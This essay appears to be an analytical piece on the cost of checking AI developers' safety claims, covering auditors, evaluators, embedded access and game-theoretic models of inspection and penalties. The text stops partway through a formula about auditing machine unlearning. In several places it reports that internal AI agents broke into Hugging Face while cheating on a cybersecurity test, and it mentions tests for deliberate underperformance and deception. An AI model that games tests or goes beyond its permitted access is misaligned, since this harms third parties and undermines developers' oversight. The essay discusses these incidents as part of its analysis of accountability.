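# The cost of checking AI systems, and whether lowering it makes developers accountable

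## What it takes to check an AI system, and who does it

The developer of an AI system knows far more about it than anyone outside the company does. Customers, governments and the public mostly have to take the developer's word that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, or that the model on sale is the one the engineers tested. To hold the developer to account for these claims, somebody has to find out whether they are true. Checking cost is everything a party spends on learning whether a system or its developer behaved as claimed, including money, computing, expert time, delay and the effort of getting access. (Game theorists who model the problem call it monitoring cost.) Much of the argument about how to govern AI depends on how large this cost is, who bears it, and whether developers would behave better if it fell.

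Take a claim of a familiar kind: this model refuses to help people make weapons.

A user can test whether an AI product refuses harmful requests in ten minutes, by making some. If she tries twelve and all are refused, she has learned that the product turned down those twelve wordings on that afternoon. She cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked her messages, or whether the model would have given the same help spread over several harmless-looking conversations. She also does not know what other customers get. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long proposal for a profession of AI auditors, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that developers run many versions of their models, some with different safeguards for particular customers. So a clean result on the best-known product is weak evidence about the others.

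A regulator could go further if the law gave it the power to demand documents and a copy of the model with the filters off. It would also need staff who can recognise a dangerous answer about, say, nerve agents. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, already test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that they have found problems that developers then fixed. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) estimate that doing such testing for a whole industry might take hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU, though they acknowledge that the estimate is rough.

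An auditor is an outside party that examines a system or a company against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. For the weapons claim, an auditor would ask for several versions of the model and for control over the filters. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an audit takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor runs a private set of test questions, tries to break the safeguards, reads the model's intermediate reasoning and interviews key staff. At the next level, the auditor also repeats a sample of the developer's own tests to see whether they ran as described, and uses statistical signatures to confirm that the model being examined is the one customers use.

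### The steps of a check, and the cost of each

Users, regulators and auditors all check an AI system in the same way. They get access, run tests, read and judge the results, and act on their judgement.

Evaluators have to negotiate for access, and sometimes give up some independence to get it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It obtained the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the examination.

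Investigators' time on site can also be short. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that in July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers investigated. They initially had two days at OpenAI and were invited back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

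Access affects which models outsiders examine, and on whose terms. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments from March 2023 to September 2026. The only ones without company involvement were of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. To get more access to a closed model than an ordinary customer has, an outsider needs the developer's consent.

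Tests have to be designed before they can be run, and running them takes computing power. Stein and colleagues rightly treat design as a separate step. Questions about weapons, for example, must be ones a specialist would recognise as useful to a weapon-maker, and they must stay secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which companies meter the use of a model. Under such an arrangement, the developer pays for the computing and could stop doing so.

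Reading the results can take a lot of work. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which saved hours but made the analysis somewhat less reliable. They acknowledged that the agents' judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident.

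Someone must then judge the results. Suppose the claim is that a model refuses to help people make weapons, and it helps with nine of the auditor's 5,000 requests. The claim sets no threshold, and a specialist must decide whether those nine answers would have been any use. Agreed standards would make this cheaper, but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards as nascent. Even a single figure can depend on the examiner's own decisions. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on software tasks depended heavily on how METR handled the data. A correct judgement about a product can also be wrong when applied to the whole company, which is the sort of mistake Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the filters on a public chatbot no longer matter if a thief copies the model's weights.

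Acting on the judgement also takes effort. A customer who leaves has to move her work to another product, and a regulator who objects may have to go to court.

### Kinds of access and kinds of check

With black-box access, an examiner can only send inputs and read outputs, as the user did with her twelve requests. White-box access adds access to the weights, architecture and training data, so an examiner could search the data for weapons material or look inside the model for signs that it deliberately underperforms on tests. Gray-box access is between the two and might include the model's reasoning or samples of internal logs. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access.

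An evaluation measures some property of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, with or without a standard to judge the result by. METR's measurement on software tasks is an example, and an outside party that does such work is called an evaluator. An audit requires a standard, such as the developer's published safety policy, and an auditor might use release checklists and staff interviews to check whether the company followed it. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, lists five things an audit might examine: the system, the design of its training, its deployment, its security, and the governance of the institutions around it.

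Audits and evaluations can both be limited to a single point in time. Continuous monitoring repeats the checks to catch changes that put earlier findings out of date. For example, a program might send the same weapons questions every night and raise an alarm when the refusal rate changes. Disclosure is information that the developer itself publishes or files about its systems, tests, safety plans or incidents, such as the system cards that companies release with new models. Readers of a disclosure don't need access to the system, but they still have to read the information, judge it and decide whether to believe it. Developers also openly withhold some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information from the public: malicious actors could use it, or it is commercially sensitive.

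Anthropic's alternative is to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November 2026, with four outside organisations. Transluce, one of the four, describes its part in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement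 but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

Researchers disagree about whether governments should examine AI systems themselves. Stein and colleagues compared nine inspection regimes in high-risk American industries and found that public bodies did more of the work where verification was costly, information was sensitive, risk was uncertain and the possible harm to third parties was high. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every stage; for radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need gray- or white-box access. However, they did not measure whether the inspections worked. Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the work, including work that needs deep access, to private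 auditors under public oversight, because governments have trouble hiring experts and keeping pace, and because Brundage and colleagues would rather not give one institution all the power over AI oversight.

### A cheap check and a cheap way to find faults

Negotiating a contract, writing the test questions and training staff cost about the same whether they serve one check or a thousand. Call this fixed cost F. Each check also adds a cost m for tokens and hours of reading, so n checks cost F + nm in total, or F/n + m each. A user with one question bears all of F and will probably stop at her twelve requests, while an auditor can spread F across the thousands of customers who use the report. Lower token prices reduce only m, so they don't help somebody who cannot get a contract. F isn't strictly a one-time cost either, because developers constantly change filters and models. Brundage and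 colleagues estimate that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

That formula does not guarantee that the check works. Detection probability is the chance that a check finds a fault that exists. In an invented example, a $10 check catches a given fault one time in a thousand, and a $2,000 check catches it half the time. Repeating the $10 check until it finds the fault would cost $10,000 on average, against $4,000 for the $2,000 check. The $10,000 figure is optimistic, since it assumes that each repetition has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the check cannot reach the fault, repeating it will not help.

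The Hugging Face break-in may be an example of that. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The break-in happened much earlier in development, so on Apollo's account no testing of the final version could have caught it. Apollo wants to do embedded work and so has an interest in making this argument, but the point about timing does not depend on its motives.

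A clean result from a weak check is also nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance beforehand that the weapons safeguard has a hole, and ignore false alarms. A clean result cuts that chance to about 2% if the check finds such holes 90% of the time, but only to about 18% if it finds them 10% of the time. A developer could advertise either result in the same words.

### Looking, finding and consequence

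A developer is held accountable for a fault only if someone checks the system, the check reveals the fault, and the developer then faces consequences. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has, the developer is held accountable for one in eight faults on average. If any step has no chance of happening, the developer is never held accountable.

People check less as they come to trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) and *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) define trust as reduced monitoring, meaning that someone checks a partner less often after the partner has behaved well. An observer can measure this kind of trust by counting checks, such as how often a user verifies a chatbot's answers or looks up how regulators audited it. When checking takes a lot of time or money, it is sensible to check less, but doing so can make it easier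 for a developer to cut corners unnoticed. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game, in which one party chooses whether to break a rule and another chooses whether to spend resources on checking.

The consequence may be a penalty, meaning any loss imposed on a developer for unsafe conduct, such as a fine, damages or an order to stop. Apollo Research argued in 2023 that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety. Stein and Dunlop (2024) observe in *Safe beyond sale* that incident reporting in healthcare works best together with standard corrective action. In the Hugging Face case, outside researchers investigated and published their findings, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety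 agreement with four firms*. Whether to impose a penalty is for a court to decide.

### Four views of what to do about the cost

Bashir and colleagues want policymakers to keep the cost of monitoring low enough for users to continue checking occasionally. They add that penalties must exceed what a developer saves by skimping on safety. Others would check rarely and raise the penalty, an approach that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. He argued in 1968 that deterrence depends on both the chance of punishment and its size, so a large fine can make up for rare inspection.

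Stein and Dunlop want governments to compel companies to report how people use AI systems and what harm results, so that regulators and civil society have information to work from. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone is not enough, because many of the important details are confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They want independent auditors with deep access to examine the whole company. Apollo Research also holds that outside testing means little without such access.

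These positions differ on four questions of fact: what checks cost, what the cheap ones detect, whether people use them, and whether auditors report what they find when the developer pays them or controls their access. Lowering the cost achieves little if cheap checks miss most faults or nobody runs them. Disclosure works only if people read what is disclosed, and nobody can impose a penalty, however large, without first detecting something to penalize. A deep audit is worth its price to outsiders only if the auditor tells them what she found.

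## The view that cheap checks keep developers honest

A company that sells to the same customers repeatedly has a reason to treat them well, since they can leave. But customers only leave over faults they know about, so someone has to check for faults. Supporters of cheap checks expect that if checking costs little, enough people will do it to protect everyone, including the many users who never check.

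The most detailed argument for this view is in *Trust as Monitoring* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), another version of their paper *Trust or Check?*. The paper uses evolutionary game theory. While ordinary game theory works out what perfectly rational players would do, evolutionary game theory assumes that people try a strategy, see how others are doing, and tend to copy those who are doing better. More successful strategies therefore spread and replace less successful ones. An outcome is stable if the population returns to it after a few people try something else.

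### The game

The game has one user and one developer and lasts ten rounds. In each round, the user decides whether to use the developer's AI system and may pay to find out whether it is safe. The developer decides once, at the start, whether to build safely. Building safely costs extra, but an unsafe developer pays a penalty, which stands for fines and legal liability. The game has no regulator to decide whether to impose the penalty, unlike the team's earlier one-round model in *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), where regulators are also players.

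| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| U | User's benefit from a safe system, per round | 4 |
| B | Developer's revenue from a user who adopts, per round | 4 |
| c | Extra cost of building safely, per round | 0.5 |
| v | Penalty for an unsafe system, per round of use | 0.1 (also 0.5 and 1) |
| μ | Risk factor: the fraction of U that an unsafe system delivers | −0.2 (also 0.2) |
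| ε | Cost of one check | 0 to 2 |
| r | Number of rounds | 10 |
| θ | Rounds of good or bad behaviour before a user checks less | 3 |
| p | Chance of a check in each round after that | 0.25 |

The units are arbitrary. If a benefit of 4 represents an hour of work saved, a checking cost of 0.5 is seven and a half minutes and a cost of 2 is half an hour. A risk factor of −0.2 means an unsafe system wastes twelve minutes of the user's time each round. If the risk factor is positive, an unsafe system is still of some use to her.

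Users have five strategies. An always-adopter uses the system in every round and never checks, and a never-adopter never uses it. A constant checker uses the system in the first round and checks in every round. She uses the system again only if the developer behaved safely in the previous round, a strategy game theorists call tit-for-tat. A truster starts as a constant checker. After three safe rounds in a row, she keeps using the system but checks only a quarter of the time, and she returns to constant checking if she finds anything unsafe. A distruster also starts as a constant checker, but after three unsafe rounds in a row she stops using the system and only occasionally checks whether the developer has improved. If it has, she returns to constant checking.

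With the numbers filled in and the penalty at 0.1, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| User's strategy | User, safe developer | User, unsafe developer | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-adopter | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never-adopter | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Constant checker | 4 − ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Truster | 4 − 0.475ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |
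| Distruster | 4 − ε | −0.08 − 0.475ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |

The argument depends mainly on how little an unsafe developer earns from a checking user, an average of 0.39 per round over ten rounds. The developer earns 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 in the first round. The user then discovers what it has done and leaves, so it earns nothing in the other nine.

Trust lowers the user's total cost of checking. When the developer is safe, a truster checks in the first three rounds and then, on average, in a quarter of the remaining seven. The truster therefore averages 4.75 checks instead of ten, at 47.5% of the constant checker's cost. The game leaves out fixed costs, which would make the saving smaller.

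### How few users need to check

If nobody checks, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 and a safe one 3.5, so cutting corners pays. If everybody checks, the unsafe developer earns 0.39 and the safe one still earns 3.5. Bashir and colleagues don't say in so many words how many checkers it takes to tip the balance, but the number follows from their payoffs. Suppose a fraction q of users check and the rest always adopt. An unsafe developer then earns

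3.9(1 − q) + 0.39q = 3.9 − 3.51q,

which is less than 3.5 once q is greater than 0.4/3.51, or about 11%. In symbols, the share needed is r(c − v) / ((r − 1)(B − v)).

A developer does better by building safely even if almost nine in ten users are entirely careless, provided that it can't tell the careful users from the careless ones and treat them differently. Users who never adopt the system hardly change this result. Even if they make up half of all users, checkers still need to be only about 13% of the total.

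The 11% figure depends on the cost of safety, which is an eighth of the developer's revenue in the simulations. If it were half, 54% of users would have to check, and above about 90%, no amount of checking would be enough. Checking also works only if the developer expects to lose future business when caught. With two rounds instead of ten, the share of users who must check rises to about 21%, and with only one round checking has no effect, because the developer already has its money when the user finds out.

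The checking cost ε doesn't appear in the formula, so lowering it affects the developer only by getting users to check.

People other than users can also do the checking. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), by Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, the media investigate developers and users act on their recommendations. This can lead to safe development and wide adoption even without effective regulators, but only if investigating is cheap enough. Like an auditor, a newspaper can spread that cost over everyone who reads its findings.

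### Developers who behave well until users trust them

The truster comes from *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020). The paper models trust as reduced monitoring in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Its default settings included the same threshold of three rounds and the same 25% chance of a later check.

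They also included an exploiter, a player who cooperates until the other side trusts it and then cheats. Trusters still did well. When cooperating cost 1, they were the most common type at checking costs up to about 0.3. But trusters who checked too rarely were easy to exploit, and at intermediate checking costs the exploiters then took over. Checking too often was wasteful, so a frequency in between was best.

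Bashir and colleagues leave the exploiter out. Their developer is either safe for all ten rounds or unsafe for all ten, which is a generous assumption because the industry updates its models constantly. In their game, an exploiter facing an always-adopter would earn 3.5 in each of three safe rounds and 3.9 in each of seven unsafe ones, for an average of 3.78. Against a truster, it would get the three safe rounds and then, on average, about three and a half unsafe rounds before a check caught it. Its average over the ten rounds would be 2.40, below the 3.5 that a safe developer earns. Trusters can therefore deter exploiters too, but they would have to make up about 20% of users, rather than the 11% needed to deter a developer that is always unsafe. They also have to keep checking often enough. If the chance of a check after the third round fell from 25% to below about 4%, an exploiter would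 earn more than a safe developer even if every user were a truster.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation*, by Perret, Han and others, extended the earlier model to other kinds of two-player game. Its main result is that trust increases cooperation most where the temptation to cheat is high. In coordination games, where a player does best by cooperating if the other player does, trusters were common but made little difference. Players who checked helped cooperation get started, but were then replaced by players who cooperated unconditionally and so avoided the cost of checking. The paper concludes that reducing high checking costs would probably do less good in such games. How much cheap checks matter in AI may therefore depend on whether skimping on safety is profitable. If a developer would build safely anyway as long as its customers stayed, cheaper checks wouldn't add much.

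When players can make mistakes, though, a single accident can end cooperation with a constant checker, because the checker retaliates and the other side retaliates in turn. A truster overlooks any accident that happens in a round she doesn't check. Because of this, trust helped even in coordination games when players sometimes erred, and in the prisoner's dilemma it helped most when they erred about 2% to 3% of the time. Safe developers never have accidents in the game of Bashir and colleagues, but real ones do, and a customer who abandoned every chatbot after its first bad answer would soon have none left to use.

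### Checks that miss

The checks in these models also never fail. Han and colleagues state in a footnote that, given a sufficient checking cost, the truster always correctly finds out what the other player did. Bashir and colleagues build the same assumption into their payoffs, so a user who pays ε learns for certain whether the system was safe in that round. The user in the weapons example learned far less from her twelve refused requests.

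Suppose instead that each check on an unsafe system finds the fault with probability d, independently of the others. The user stays until a check finds the fault, and the developer earns money in the meantime. If d is 50%, the share of users who must check in every round rises only from 11% to 13%, because a user who misses the fault in the first round will probably find it in the second or third. If d is 10%, the share is 29%. If d is below about 2.4%, safe work doesn't pay even if every user checks in every round.

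So the argument holds for mediocre checks but not for very weak ones. A cheap check that can never detect the fault could even do harm by making users trust a system without good reason.

### Why users stop checking

If 11% of users check and developers respond by building safely, each checker spends ε to learn something she already expects. She could stop checking, save ε, and still use the same safe system. Others will reason the same way, or copy users who are better off because they don't check, until so few users check that unsafe development becomes profitable again.

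Checking then becomes worthwhile again, as long as its cost, ε, is low. Against an unsafe developer, a user who always adopts loses 0.8 in every round, while one who always checks loses it only in the first, so checking saves 0.72 per round on average. If a fraction s of developers are safe, checking is worthwhile when 0.72(1 − s) is greater than ε. Users are indifferent between the two strategies when s = 1 − ε/0.72.

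This gives a mixed state in which about 89% of users always adopt, 11% check constantly, and only some developers are safe. The share of safe developers would be 86% at a checking cost of 0.1, 31% at 0.5, and zero at 0.72.

Bashir and colleagues list this state as a candidate equilibrium, with the same 89% and 11%, but rule it out, arguing that the safe share would have to exceed 100%. That is correct if the risk factor is positive, but in their main simulations it is −0.2, and the state exists at any checking cost between 0 and 0.72. The exclusion looks like a sign error. They reject the similar mixture of always-adopters and distrusters for the same reason, and that state also exists at low checking costs.

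The mistake hides some of the best evidence for their own view. In this mixed state, cheap checks keep most developers behaving safely even though the penalty is only 0.1, far too small to deter anyone.

A population would not settle in this state, however. If the only users were always-adopters and constant checkers, the shares would cycle around it under replicator dynamics (equations in which strategies grow in proportion to their success). Users check less, developers cut corners, users start checking again, and developers improve. Over a full cycle, the share of safe developers averages 86% when a check costs 0.1. Trusters would gradually replace the constant checkers, since they get the same protection while spending less on checks, and the average would then be about 93%. The danger comes in the part of the cycle when so many developers are unsafe that users do better by giving up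 on AI systems altogether.

### What happens as checks get more expensive

Bashir and colleagues ran the game in three ways. High checking costs caused problems in all three, but the level at which costs became too high differed.

The replicator dynamics started with equal numbers of every strategy and a penalty of 0.1. At the lowest checking cost, developers quickly converged on safe work. At a cost of 0.5, safe development rose and fell in cycles, and always-adopters were the most common users most of the time. At a cost of 1, always-adopters did best at first, but never-adopters then replaced them and safe development collapsed.

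A simple explanation for these results is that the mixed state exists at 0.5, where the cycles appear, but not at 1, where the collapse occurs. If an hour of saved work is worth 4, the limit of 0.72 is about eleven minutes per check. The user who spent ten minutes on her twelve requests would be just under that limit, if she could determine for certain from those requests whether the developer was safe.

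The second analysis uses small populations of 100 users and 100 developers, where chance affects the outcome. Players tend only weakly to copy success. When a player compares herself with someone earning 4 more per round, she copies that person about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if they earn the same. When a check cost less than about 0.2, trusters and distrusters were the dominant users. At costs of 0.5 and 1 they lost their advantage, and most users either always adopted or never did, depending on the size of the penalty. Adding trusters and distrusters to the game increased adoption at every checking cost.

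This method assumes that new strategies appear so rarely that the population is nearly always uniform, and it measures how much time the population spends in each uniform state. Its results therefore can't show a lasting mixture of 11% checkers and 89% careless users.

In the third analysis, Bashir and colleagues replaced copying with reinforcement learning, in which each simulated player learns by trial and error from its own payoffs. Safe development lasted much longer under this method. With free checks, developers became safe, and users spread evenly over the four strategies that involve adopting. At a cost of 1, more users became always-adopters, but enough trusters remained to keep developers safe. At a cost of 1.5, the trusters declined and more developers turned unsafe. Constant checkers and trusters died out quickly only at a cost of 2, half the value of the product, leaving unsafe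 developers whom nobody used.

The authors take this as a sign that trust and cooperation are more robust among players who learn this way. They may be right, but two settings of the simulation could account for some of the result. The exploration rate is 0.05, so players choose a strategy at random 5% of the time. Three of the five user strategies involve checking, so 3% of users are checking at any moment even if every user has learned not to. That is less than the 11% needed to keep safe work profitable. At an exploration rate of about 19%, random choices alone would be enough.

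The learning rate is also 0.05, so after each game a player moves its estimate of a strategy's value 5% of the way towards its latest payoff. When checks cost 1, a truster earns 3.525 and would earn 4 by always adopting. If her estimate for always adopting starts at zero, she has to try it 42 times before it looks better than her current strategy. She tries it by chance about once in a hundred games, so the change takes around 4,200 games. The trusters who remained at a cost of 1 might therefore have been slow to learn that always adopting earns more. Real users are also slow to change their habits, so this may be realistic, but it is a different explanation from trust being worth the cost.

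### What the penalty is doing

Bashir and colleagues identify three long-run outcomes: nobody adopts AI systems and developers are unsafe, everybody adopts unsafe systems, or everybody adopts safe ones. They say the third arises when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and the cost of checking is low enough for users to check at least occasionally.

Their stability analysis supports only the first half of that sentence. The safe, widely adopted outcome is stable exactly when the penalty v is greater than the safety cost c. The cost of checking makes no difference, because everyone in that outcome adopts without checking. Both the replicator and the learning simulations set the penalty at 0.1 and the safety cost at 0.5, so the outcome isn't stable at any checking cost above zero.

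Whether the cost of checking matters depends on whom an unsafe system hurts. If the risk factor is positive, the user benefits even from an unsafe system, perhaps because the harm falls on other people. Always adopting is then her best strategy whatever the developer does, and she wouldn't check even if checking were free. Whether developers are safe then depends only on whether the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. This matches the runs with a risk factor of 0.2, in which users adopted widely with or without the trust-based strategies, and safe development relied on strong penalties.

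This seems to me the most serious limit on the case for cheap user checks, because many of the worst fears about AI involve harm to people other than the user. A chatbot that would help somebody else build a weapon may still be excellent for the person using it.

Cheap checks can help more if unsafe systems hurt their users. The outcome in which nobody adopts is then always stable, however large the penalty, because a developer with no customers faces no penalty and has no reason to spend money on safety. If the penalty also exceeds the cost of safety, the good outcome is stable too, and which of the two a population reaches depends on where it starts.

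When checking costs are low, careful users can enter a bad market early and reward the few safe developers in it. A user who always adopts and can't tell developers apart comes out ahead only if more than about 17% of them are safe. A user who always checks can leave after one bad round, so at a checking cost of 0.1 she comes out ahead even if as few as 4.4% are safe. This advantage disappears once a check costs 0.6 or more.

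To lower the cost of checking, Bashir and colleagues recommend greater transparency, standardised documentation, and accessible audits and evaluation reports. The game includes none of these measures, and ε is a number that the modellers set. They assume that publishing more lowers the cost of checking, and they don't consider who would bear the cost of publishing. If only safe developers bore an extra documentation cost of 0.1 per round, the share of checkers needed would rise from 11% to 14%. The documentation would still be worthwhile if it persuaded many more users to check.

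The penalty also has no source in the model. The paper describes it as a punishment for detected unsafe behaviour, but in the payoff table an unsafe developer pays it in every round of use, even when all its customers are always-adopters, who never check. In effect, the game assumes that unsafe behaviour is always detected, at no cost to anyone. Users who check reduce the developer's total fine, because they leave after one round.

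If the penalty applied only when users found the fault, a developer whose customers all adopted without checking would get a payoff of 4 by cutting corners and 3.5 by building safely. No fine could change that, because no user would find the fault, so the safe, widely adopted outcome would never be stable. If inspectors checked instead and caught one unsafe round in ten, a penalty of 1 would reduce the payoff from cutting corners by only 0.1 on average, and the penalty would have to exceed 5 to make building safely the better choice.

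## The view that penalties can replace frequent checks

Inspecting an AI developer takes expert time and computing power, while a government can raise a fine at almost no cost. Gary Becker's argument for rare inspections and heavy fines rests on this difference. If a developer weighs its gain from breaking a rule against its expected loss, rare inspections with heavy fines can deter it as well as frequent inspections with light fines, and cost less.

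In symbols, suppose a developer saves c by skipping safety work on a new model. Inspectors examine a share a of new models, an inspection finds the violation with probability d, and the developer then pays a penalty v. Skipping the work costs the developer a × d × v on average, so building safely is the better choice when

a × d × v > c.

*Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) calculates a firm's expected fine in the same way. If the developer saves $10 million by breaking the rules, inspections catch violations half the time and the penalty is $100 million, inspectors must examine just over 20% of new models to make violations unprofitable. If the penalty is $1 billion, just over 2% is enough.

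### Inspectors who can stop looking

In Becker's calculation, a government picks an inspection rate and keeps to it. But an inspector, like a user, has little reason to keep paying for checks once developers behave well, and developers may cut corners again when she stops.

Game theorists look for a pair of rates at which neither side wants to change. This is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that each side acts unpredictably, with fixed probabilities. The developer is indifferent between obeying and cheating when a × d × v = c, so the inspection rate is

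a = c / (d × v).

Suppose an inspection costs ε and catching a violation is worth G to the inspector. If a share x of models violate the rules, inspecting gains her x × d × G on average. She is indifferent when this equals ε, so the violation rate is

x = ε / (d × G).

The developer's saving and penalty therefore determine how often the inspector checks, and the inspector's cost and gain determine how often the developer cheats. The table uses the same invented developer, with a penalty of $100 million, an inspection cost of $1 million and a gain to the inspector of $10 million from each catch.

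| | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Models with an uncaught violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Half the inspection cost | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| Twice the penalty | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| Twice the detection probability | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in 1989 that doubling the penalty for violations halves inspections but leaves the rate of violations unchanged. Developers do cheat less when the penalty first rises, but the inspector then finds fewer violations and inspects less, until cheating is as attractive as before. With fewer inspections, more violations go uncaught than at the start. Halving the cost of an inspection, however, halves violations.

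This is a strong argument for cheap checks, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that the inspector's gain G does not change with the fine v. If she keeps the fine, G equals v, and doubling the fine halves violations as well as inspections.

The other is that both sides make all-or-nothing choices at a constant cost. In Lambin and Raizonville's model, a firm chooses how likely it is to comply, each further improvement costs more than the last, and the regulator's audits get more expensive in the same way. If both costs grow with the square of effort and the firm starts at 50% compliance, the model's equations imply that doubling the fine raises compliance to 67%, even though the regulator cuts audits by a third. Halving the cost of audits raises compliance by the same amount. Fewer audits therefore offset some of the benefit of a higher penalty, but not necessarily all of it.

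### Inspectors who commit in advance

Now suppose a law obliges the inspector to examine 21% of new models, and developers know that she will. Cheating loses money on average, so every developer builds safely. The inspections cost an average of $210,000 per new model. Without the law, if each uncaught violation does $10 million of harm, the inspector's costs and the harm together average $2 million per new model.

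Tsebelis's result then reverses. If the penalty doubles, the law can cut the inspection rate to about 10.5% and developers will still obey, as Becker argued. Cheaper inspections save the same amount of money but prevent no further violations, because developers are already obeying.

A promise to check at a set rate is hard to keep. An inspector who has deterred everyone finds nothing year after year, so her budget looks like an obvious target for cuts. Developers must also be able to see that she is keeping to the rate, or the promise won't deter them.

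A regulator can make such a promise if a statute fixes how often it inspects and protects the money to do so. A regulator with a discretionary budget is closer to Tsebelis's inspector. An auditor can commit by contract to arrive on certain dates and run a certain number of tests, but she still decides how hard to look, and on a fixed fee she earns more per hour by looking less. Users can hardly commit at all, because each decides for herself whether to check this week and the developer can't see her decision. Scheduling an automatic nightly test is a sort of commitment, but it won't deter a developer that doesn't know about it.

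### Regulators who save money by not looking

*Trust AI Regulation?* models users, developers and regulators in a single round, and the problem there is worse than in the inspection game. The regulator receives income whenever a user adopts an AI system, whether or not the regulator enforces any rules. Enforcement and punishment both cost it money, and catching a violator earns it nothing, so it always does better by not enforcing. Raising the punishment for developers makes no difference, because the regulator won't impose it.

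One remedy in the model is for the government to reward regulators that catch unsafe developers, which turns the situation back into an inspection game. In one set of simulations, regulators spent 0.5 to enforce and earned 1.5 for catching an unsafe developer, after the expense of punishing it. Developers saved 0.5 by skipping safety work and lost 1.5 if punished. If all users adopt, the formulas above imply that a third of regulators enforce and a third of developers are unsafe. Doubling the punishment would halve the share of regulators who enforce but still leave a third of developers unsafe.

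The simulated populations did not settle at those shares. From some starting points, regulators and developers cycled, with enforcement rising after safety fell and lapsing after safety recovered. From others, users gave up on AI before regulators acted. Rewarding regulators for catching violators also has a drawback, because a regulator that depends on the reward needs violations to continue.

The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcing the rules. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its income of 4 from adoption, so it has a reason to keep checking even when there are no violations to find, as if it had committed to do so. In the simulations, this led to safe development and wide adoption when enforcement cost 0.5, but it was not enough when enforcement cost 5, which is more than the regulator's income. The cost of checking therefore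 matters here too, but through its effect on the regulator's budget.

In this version, users learn the regulator's record accurately and for free. Real users would have to find out whether a regulator inspects properly, which may be no easier than finding out whether a developer builds safely.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play this game. Three copies of either GPT-4o or Mistral Large played the user, developer and regulator, with the payoffs described in the prompt. The models were less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicted. With GPT-4o, regulators enforced the rules more often than predicted, especially when the reward for catching a violation was large, but users still mostly refused to trust the AI system.

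The results on users who trust conditionally are confusing. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that conditional trust tended to make developers and regulators behave worse, yet they write in the caption to their one-shot GPT-4o results that it promoted trust, enforcement and safe development. The two language models also behaved differently from each other. The experiment is better evidence about how these two models respond to a description of payoffs than about what a government agency would do.

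### An audit game for deleted data

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, apply the inspection game to companies' duty under European and Chinese law to delete people's personal data on request. Even after the data is deleted, a model trained on it still carries traces of it. Machine unlearning is a set of methods for removing those traces without retraining the model from scratch. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to do it incompletely, and an auditor can detect the remaining traces only with statistical tests.

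Let L measure how loosely the company has deleted the data, with zero meaning complete removal. In the model, a single test misses the leftovers with a probability of about e^(−L), and a company that fails any test pays a fine v. If each test costs k, the auditor does best to run

n = ln(vL/k) / L

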